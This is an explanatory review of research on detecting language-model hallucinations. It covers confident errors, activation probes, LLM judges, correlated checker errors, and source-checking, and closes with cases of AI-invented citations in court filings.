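A better uncertainty score doesn't help detect a false answer if the model is certain of it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it knows the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again after an introduction unrelated to the facts. In the introduction, either a child asks for help with a school project or two students prepare for a test. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong.

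One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model and the measure, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the "certain" side of the threshold.

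These errors weren't just noise, because they tended to recur on the same questions. Of the trivia questions that the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B got wrong with certainty under at least one introduction, 36% produced such errors under both, compared with an overlap of only 8% for randomly chosen groups of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning also seemed to make the model more certain of its errors. With the child's introduction, about a fifth of the pretrained Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A model with 27 billion parameters was no less certain in its errors than one with 9 billion.

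In the introduction about the students, Alice is smarter than Bob, Bob needs only half marks to pass, and the model has to answer as Bob, so some wrong answers may be reasonable role play. That objection doesn't apply to the child's request, which produced similar results. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out errors where the model had learned the wrong fact. Those errors can have just as high a certainty, so the study's figures don't show what share of all false answers are high-certainty.

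### Probes for false answers

A model's activations may carry information about an error that its outputs don't show. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on questions about company filings, such as how much a line in the accounts changed from one year to the next. Training the probe took four steps:

1. Three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions each, and a program marked each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the correct number.
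2. For each answer, Wang recorded the activations two-thirds of the way through the network and averaged them over the answer's tokens, giving a list of numbers **h**.
3. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, found the weights **w** and constant *b* for which σ(**w** · **h** + *b*) best predicted whether an answer was right. The function σ turns any number into a probability.
4. Wang tested the probe on questions about filings that it had not trained on.

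To find confident errors, Wang had the models answer each question eight more times and looked at the cases where all eight answers agreed with the original. Semantic entropy would be zero for these answers. The AUROCs below are for those cases only:

| Model | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Best signal from the model's outputs | Probe on the question alone | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
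| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The output signals, token probabilities and the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true, were only slightly better than chance at detecting false answers. The probes clearly did better, but a probe applied to the activations before the model had written anything did nearly as well as one applied to the answer. Much of the probes' success therefore probably came from detecting how hard the question was, rather than whether the particular answer was false.

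A further test suggests that 0.5 is too low a baseline. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which contains no learned knowledge, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot with 800 questions. Random networks preserve some surface features of a text, such as its length and wording, and these help predict errors. The probes on trained models scored higher, though the margin was modest for Llama.

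The probes were most useful for wrong calculations and wrong signs, such as when a model had read the right figures but added instead of subtracting. On these errors, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for a combination of all the output signals. The gap was smaller when the model had picked the wrong figure from the filing.

A firm could have people check the most suspicious answers. If reviewers checked 20% of Qwen's answers, they would find 45% of the errors using the probe's ranking, 37% using the model's own verdicts, and 20% choosing at random. For Llama, whose outputs showed more doubt when it was wrong, the probe and the combined output signals each found 38%.

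### Flagging invented names as they are written

A reader can't tell from a single score which part of a long answer to distrust. Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score every token as the model writes, so software can highlight a suspicious name, date or citation as soon as it appears.

The researchers collected thousands of long answers on subjects such as biology, law and the lives of famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates and references and searched the web for evidence of each one. If it found none for an item, the researchers labelled that item as invented, so some true but obscure details may be mislabelled. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84%. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

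Often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The researchers therefore trained on every token in a phrase at first, then gradually shifted the focus to the token with the highest score. They trained both a plain linear probe and a version that also makes small adjustments to the model's weights, which can change what the model writes. A penalty on such changes kept the text almost the same, with little loss of accuracy.

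On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the version with adjusted weights and 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long texts. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the better probe caught 72% of the invented items. An answer with 40 correct names and dates would then have about four of them wrongly flagged, which would still annoy readers.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to make models abstain. When any token's score passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a phrase such as "I don't know". Without this check, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The check made the model's attempted answers more accurate, but reducing false answers substantially also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this loss too large for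 practical use.

The method is also less suited to detecting false claims about how real things are related. If a model wrongly says that one famous physicist taught another, both names are real, and there may be no single invented word to flag.

### How far probes carry over to new tasks

A probe would be much more useful if a developer could train it once and apply it everywhere, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Wang's probes lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when they were trained on one set of financial questions and tested on another, and in those tests they usually did worse than the output signals. Farquhar and colleagues' probe also got worse on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on.

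The probes for invented names generalized better to other kinds of text. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on general factual text and trivia, and the linear probe still had an AUROC of about 0.87 on medical questions. On mathematics problems, which contain few names to invent, the AUROC was 0.86 for the 70-billion-parameter model. When tested on short trivia questions, a probe trained only on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of a probe trained on trivia. The gap was about 0.10 when a probe trained on short answers, which are much easier to label, was tested on long ones.

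The variety of the training data may explain the difference. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers on many subjects, while Wang trained each probe on one set of similar questions. A probe trained on a narrow set can do well by learning which kinds of question in that set are hard, but that won't help it on another set. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by training probes on financial questions of many kinds.

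Probes also work on text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues ran one model's answers through a different model and applied the second model's probe, which typically lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. The probe therefore can't depend entirely on signs of uncertainty that exist only inside the model that wrote the answer. It may partly measure whether a statement is unfamiliar to the model that processes it. This would explain why probes on larger models did better and why answers from larger models were harder to check. It would also mean that a probe can miss errors that both models share, a problem discussed in "Checking answers with a second model or outside sources".

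### Errors in long reasoning

Reasoning models can write for pages before they answer, so a wrong answer may come from a single bad step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on hard mathematics problems, using two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A program that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The researchers had decided in advance that a lead below 0.05 would not be good evidence that a probe used information beyond the text, and the probe's lead was below that for both models.

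They then asked what kinds of failure the probe detected. They restarted the model from many points in each piece of failed reasoning, usually eight times per point, and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. In some cases, the model couldn't solve the problem even from the start. In others, it could still succeed until one step, after which almost every continuation failed. The rest were near misses, in which the model could still reach the right answer until the end.

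For the larger model, the probe estimated at least a 50% chance of being right for 81% of the attempts ruined by one step, so a detector with that threshold would miss them. It would also miss 47% of the near misses. A lower threshold would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. These miss rates are compatible with an AUROC of 0.81, because the AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks answers. The probe was well calibrated overall, but most of the model's answers were right, so its estimates rarely fell below 50%.

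The activations alone do not determine the order of these two miss rates. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same activations, using the results of the restarts as labels, and it scored near misses as less suspicious than attempts ruined by one step. The two probes differed in several ways besides their labels, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

No single probe found the fatal step better than a rule that ignored the content and always picked a point a fixed fraction of the way through the text, near the end. For the smaller model, a probe trained for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the activations may contain some information about where the reasoning failed. The labels may have been too rough to reveal more, because each step's success rate was estimated from only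 a few restarts.

### Which detector suits which error

Tong and colleagues distinguish four types of error and argue that they need different detectors. If a model lacks a fact or its reasoning is unstable, its answers should vary, and probes or measures of uncertainty should help. If a word in the question distracts the model, it may give the same wrong answer every time, but removing the word should change the answer.

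A detector built on that last idea starts with the model's answer and one alternative. It removes each keyword from the question in turn to find the one that most affects the model's preference between the two answers, then leaves that keyword out and repeats the test on the rest. If a misleading keyword caused a wrong answer, removing it should let the model switch to the right one, and the clue supporting the right answer should now have a strong effect. If the original answer was right, removing the crucial clue should leave the model undecided, and the remaining keywords should have less effect. A classifier learns to distinguish these two patterns.

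The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column includes only questions where the model had given the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. GSM8K is a set of math word problems.

| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Best of three methods that use internal signals | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
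| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

Semantic entropy was almost useless on the scientist questions whose facts the model knew, while keyword removal did very well. Those questions have a two-candidate format, which suits keyword removal. The keyword-removal detector, trained only on questions about scientists, also transferred well to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, with an AUROC of 0.931, but these had the same format.

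Detectors match types of error less closely than the theory suggests. Keyword removal scored highest on TriviaQA, where distraction causes only a small share of the errors. On GSM8K, Tong and colleagues attribute 47.1% of the errors to distraction, yet methods that use internal signals did better there. They suggest that errors in mathematics build up over many steps, so removing one word from the question reveals less. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both compare repeated answers, but on GSM8K one scored 0.790 and the other 0.503, so the details of a method can matter as much as the kind of signal it uses.

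Testing every keyword twice also takes many runs of the model. Tong and colleagues reduced the number of runs by first using the model's attention to pick out the most promising words, which lowered the AUROC on the known facts only slightly, from 0.910 to 0.906. The detector needs access to the model's internals, and for open-ended questions another model must supply the alternative answer.

One reason to combine several detectors is that their users usually can't tell in advance which type of error to expect. On GSM8K, adding either internal signals or a measure of uncertainty to keyword removal raised the AUROC from 0.747 to 0.821. Facts that the model has learned wrongly are harder to catch, because it can repeat them as consistently as correct ones. For these errors, Tong and colleagues recommend comparing the answer with outside evidence.

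## Checking answers with a second model or outside sources

If a model has learned a falsehood as fact, a checker that doesn't share the mistake could still catch it. How much a checker must know to tell false statements from true ones is partly a mathematical question.

### A detector that receives only true statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes detection as a game between a detector and an adversary. Both start with a list of possible worlds, each a complete set of true statements. The list may be infinite.

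1. The adversary secretly picks one world as the real one, and a set of statements that a language model produces.
2. The adversary reveals the true statements one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one.
3. After each statement, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to particular worlds and whether the model produces them. It then guesses whether the model produces any false statements.

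The detector wins if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point.

The number puzzle from the discussion of truth and breadth shows how a detector can fail. The statements are whole numbers, and either all of them are true or all but one are. Suppose the model produces every number, so it is truthful only if there is no exception. The adversary holds back the number 1 and reveals others. If the detector never accuses the model, the adversary never reveals 1, so 1 is the exception and the detector is wrong forever. If the detector accuses the model, the adversary reveals 1, holds back the smallest number still unseen, and waits for another accusation. If the accusations keep coming, the adversary eventually reveals every number, which means the detector keeps accusing a model that was truthful all along.

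Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed on exactly those lists of worlds where a learner could identify the real world from the same true statements. Mark Gold posed the learner's problem, called language identification, in 1967. It resembles a child's task of inferring a grammar from valid sentences, with few examples of invalid ones. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative", and Dana Angluin's work after Gold's showed that very few lists allow identification.

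Half of the proof is simple, because a learner that has identified the real world can check the model's statements against it. The other half shows that a working detector would let the learner identify the real world, which is usually impossible. The learner can rule out any world that lacks a true statement the adversary has revealed, but this test never rules out a world that contains all the true statements plus some false ones. To find those worlds, the learner runs the detector on each remaining world as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually flags the worlds with extra falsehoods, and the learner picks the first world on the list that passes both tests.

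Detection becomes possible for every list of worlds if the adversary must eventually reveal every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector checks whether the model produces any statement labelled false and flags the model as soon as it finds one. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training on human feedback, but the detector in the proof only has to look up labels, because the adversary eventually reveals one for every falsehood the model could produce. A real detector learns from a limited set of labels and has to judge new statements. The theorem doesn't establish how many labels that takes, or what happens when some of them are wrong.

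The negative result is also less discouraging than it sounds, because the game requires more than most users need. The detector has to succeed in every world on the list, and it must conclude that a model hallucinates even if only one statement among trillions is false. The game involves no prompts and no verdicts on individual answers, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches nine false answers in ten. Karbasi and colleagues argue that a task which is impossible with unlimited error-free examples and computing time must be even harder in practice. However, the game also differs from practice in how it scores detectors. Only a detector's eventual guesses count, so it could be wrong for any finite time and still win.

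### A second model as judge

Paying people to label answers is expensive, so developers often use another language model as a judge. The judge receives an answer and a definition of the error to look for, and returns a verdict, often with a probability. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts instead of writing text. The test had 9,852 items covering five kinds of error.

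Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty answers it flags and the share of sound answers it passes. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-6 Sol scored 80.4% on a collection of answers into which GPT-4o had inserted factual errors. On ordinary answers by older models, which people had marked up for errors, it scored 67.3% and wrongly flagged 48% of the sound answers. Combining the two collections gives 81.6%, higher than either score, because most of the sound answers come from the easier collection. The 67.3% score is probably a better guide to how the judge would do on errors that arise naturally.

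GPT-6 Sol's confidence was a poor warning of its mistakes. It reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. The smaller GPT-6 Luna also made more errors in the highest confidence range than in any other. Still, the figures imply that GPT-6 Sol's less confident verdicts were about three times as likely to be wrong, so a person who rechecked that 12% would find about 31% of the errors. Cloudflare's clef made only 10% of its errors at such high confidence, but it was that confident in only a quarter of its verdicts. GPT-6 Sol wrote down its own estimate, while the decision models returned a probability for each verdict, so their confidence figures aren't strictly comparable.

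Voting among three decision models did worse than using the best one alone on three of the five kinds of error, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. It worked better to use the strongest model and add another only when the first was unsure. On factual errors and departures from a supplied source, this method matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of the cost.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

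A second opinion is useful only if the second checker tends to be right when the first is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, published in November, express this with a standard formula. If two checkers accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

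*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%:

| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept | Share of the better checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

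Each checker has the same accuracy in all three rows. In the last row, the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than the better checker's verdict alone.

To measure real correlations between models' errors, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims from five collections were true. They read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to "Yes" and from a probe on its activations. Because models tend to answer "Yes" too often, the researchers adjusted the thresholds until both methods accepted the same share of claims. Both models in a pair then accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their outputs and 9.1% when judged by their probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.28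 for probes and 0.25 for outputs, so reading the activations didn't make the checkers more independent.

Choosing a judge from a different model family helped little. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models. Adding more judges also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

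Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" can't both be true, so two models that accept both sentences share an error. If both accept only the false sentence, though, there is no contradiction, and their error looks the same as agreement on the truth. In tests with such pairs of claims, up to 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, depending on the collection of claims. Contradictions alone could prove at most 11% false. On simple facts about numbers, cities and translations, less than 3% of agreements were false.

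In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, probes also improved most on a model's own confidence where confident errors were common. For each model, they took the half of the claims on which its probability of "Yes" was furthest from 50%, and compared how well the probe and that probability separated true claims from false ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 39% of these confident verdicts were wrong. The probes did better for every model there, with median leads in AUROC of 0.18 and 0.30 for the two kinds of probe. On three other collections, where 17% to 26% of confident verdicts were wrong, the simpler probe's median lead was only 0.01 to 0.05.

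The models in this study gave one-word verdicts on prepared claims, without reasoning or searching. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors could be more correlated when one model judges another's answers. They also suggest that some claims, such as popular misconceptions, mislead every model. Evidence from outside the models is a better remedy for those.

### Comparing an answer with sources

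Software that checks an answer against sources usually splits the answer into claims, searches for documents about each one, and compares each claim with the documents it finds.

Suppose an answer says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and that it soon became one of the world's most important bridges. The software can check the date but not the second claim, because "soon" and "important" have no agreed meaning here. Splitting an answer into separate claims can also remove the context needed to understand a claim. If the answer said "it opened in 1932", the software would have to replace "it" with the bridge's name before searching.

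Splitting an answer is still worthwhile, because a judge that reads the whole answer can miss a single error. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Perplexity's decision model caught 96% of answers with at least three passages that departed from the source, but only 57% of those with one such passage.

If the search finds nothing, the claim may still be true, so the software should report that it found no evidence. Trusting an unreliable page is a worse failure. According to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), the firm Trellner Research traced 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages to a network of three websites, which had become the third-largest source of evidence for product recommendations by Perplexity, an AI search service. A checker that relies on the same pages as the answer will confirm the answer's mistakes, just as a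 second model with the same misconception would.

A link to a source doesn't prove that anyone checked the claim against it. The AI Downside also describes an audit by Haus Research of 1,826 citations that Perplexity gave for claims about technology companies. In 34.7% of them, the page either wouldn't open or contained none of the figures Perplexity cited it for.

Comparison can fail even with the right document in hand. In one example from Liu and colleagues' tests, a news report says that three alleged attackers were killed and the summary says four. To measure how well judges catch such errors, the researchers supplied the source for 2,675 answers, of which people had marked 943 as containing something the source contradicted or didn't support:

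| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |

The two models had identical scores but opposite weaknesses. GPT-6 Sol raised more false alarms (about 36% of its flags, compared with about 8% for Perplexity's model), while Perplexity's model missed more errors. A publisher of drug information might prefer GPT-6 Sol and have people review its many flags, while software that automatically deletes flagged sentences would remove fewer correct ones with Perplexity's model. Perplexity's model caught 42% of the answers whose only errors were subtle, compared with 71% of the other faulty answers.

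These tests measured faithfulness to the source, so a judge that did well on them could still accept a false statement copied from an unreliable page.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good test of whether people use the checks they have. A citation names a specific case, and courts keep public records, so citations are much easier to check than most claims. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers worldwide have had warning of the problem since then.

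Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out most mere allegations and any inventions that went unnoticed. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had grown to 2,334 decisions by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

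New cases may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered. The recent counts will probably rise, however, as he finds more cases from those quarters. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, but it held only 712 when that year began, so he must have found the other 232 later.

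*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup page for checking whether a case exists, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Since 2024, the organisation has also offered a service that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its records. The service would flag an invented case, but it may also flag a real one that is missing from the records, so the lawyer still has to look further into any flagged citation.

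Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026, partly for citing four cases that don't exist. She had filed the brief in a federal lawsuit in 2025, when the free checks were already available. The opposing side reported the missing cases about two weeks later, and the federal court couldn't find them with standard research tools. When told to produce them, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a hearing, and the court fined her $7,500.

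The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February after finding that she had used AI to draft much or all of a brief and hadn't verified it. In April, the Sixth Circuit ruled that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use (AEI, *A Ceaseless Struggle Stopping Attorneys from Citing Fake AI Generated Content*). When lawyers don't check their citations, other people have to. In October, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

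Courts have an opposing side with a reason to check citations, but academic publishing usually doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which estimated at least 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Software that searches real documents reduces the need to check answers but doesn't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools of this kind gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but three late April 2026 entries in Charlotin's database attribute invented cases to legal research companies' products.

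Looking up a citation also can't show whether a real case supports the argument. The Cleveland lawyer's brief cited four invented cases and misrepresented seven real ones, and all seven real cases would have passed the lookup. Hicks recommends reading each cited case carefully to catch this kind of error, and searching separately for later rulings that may have overturned the case.
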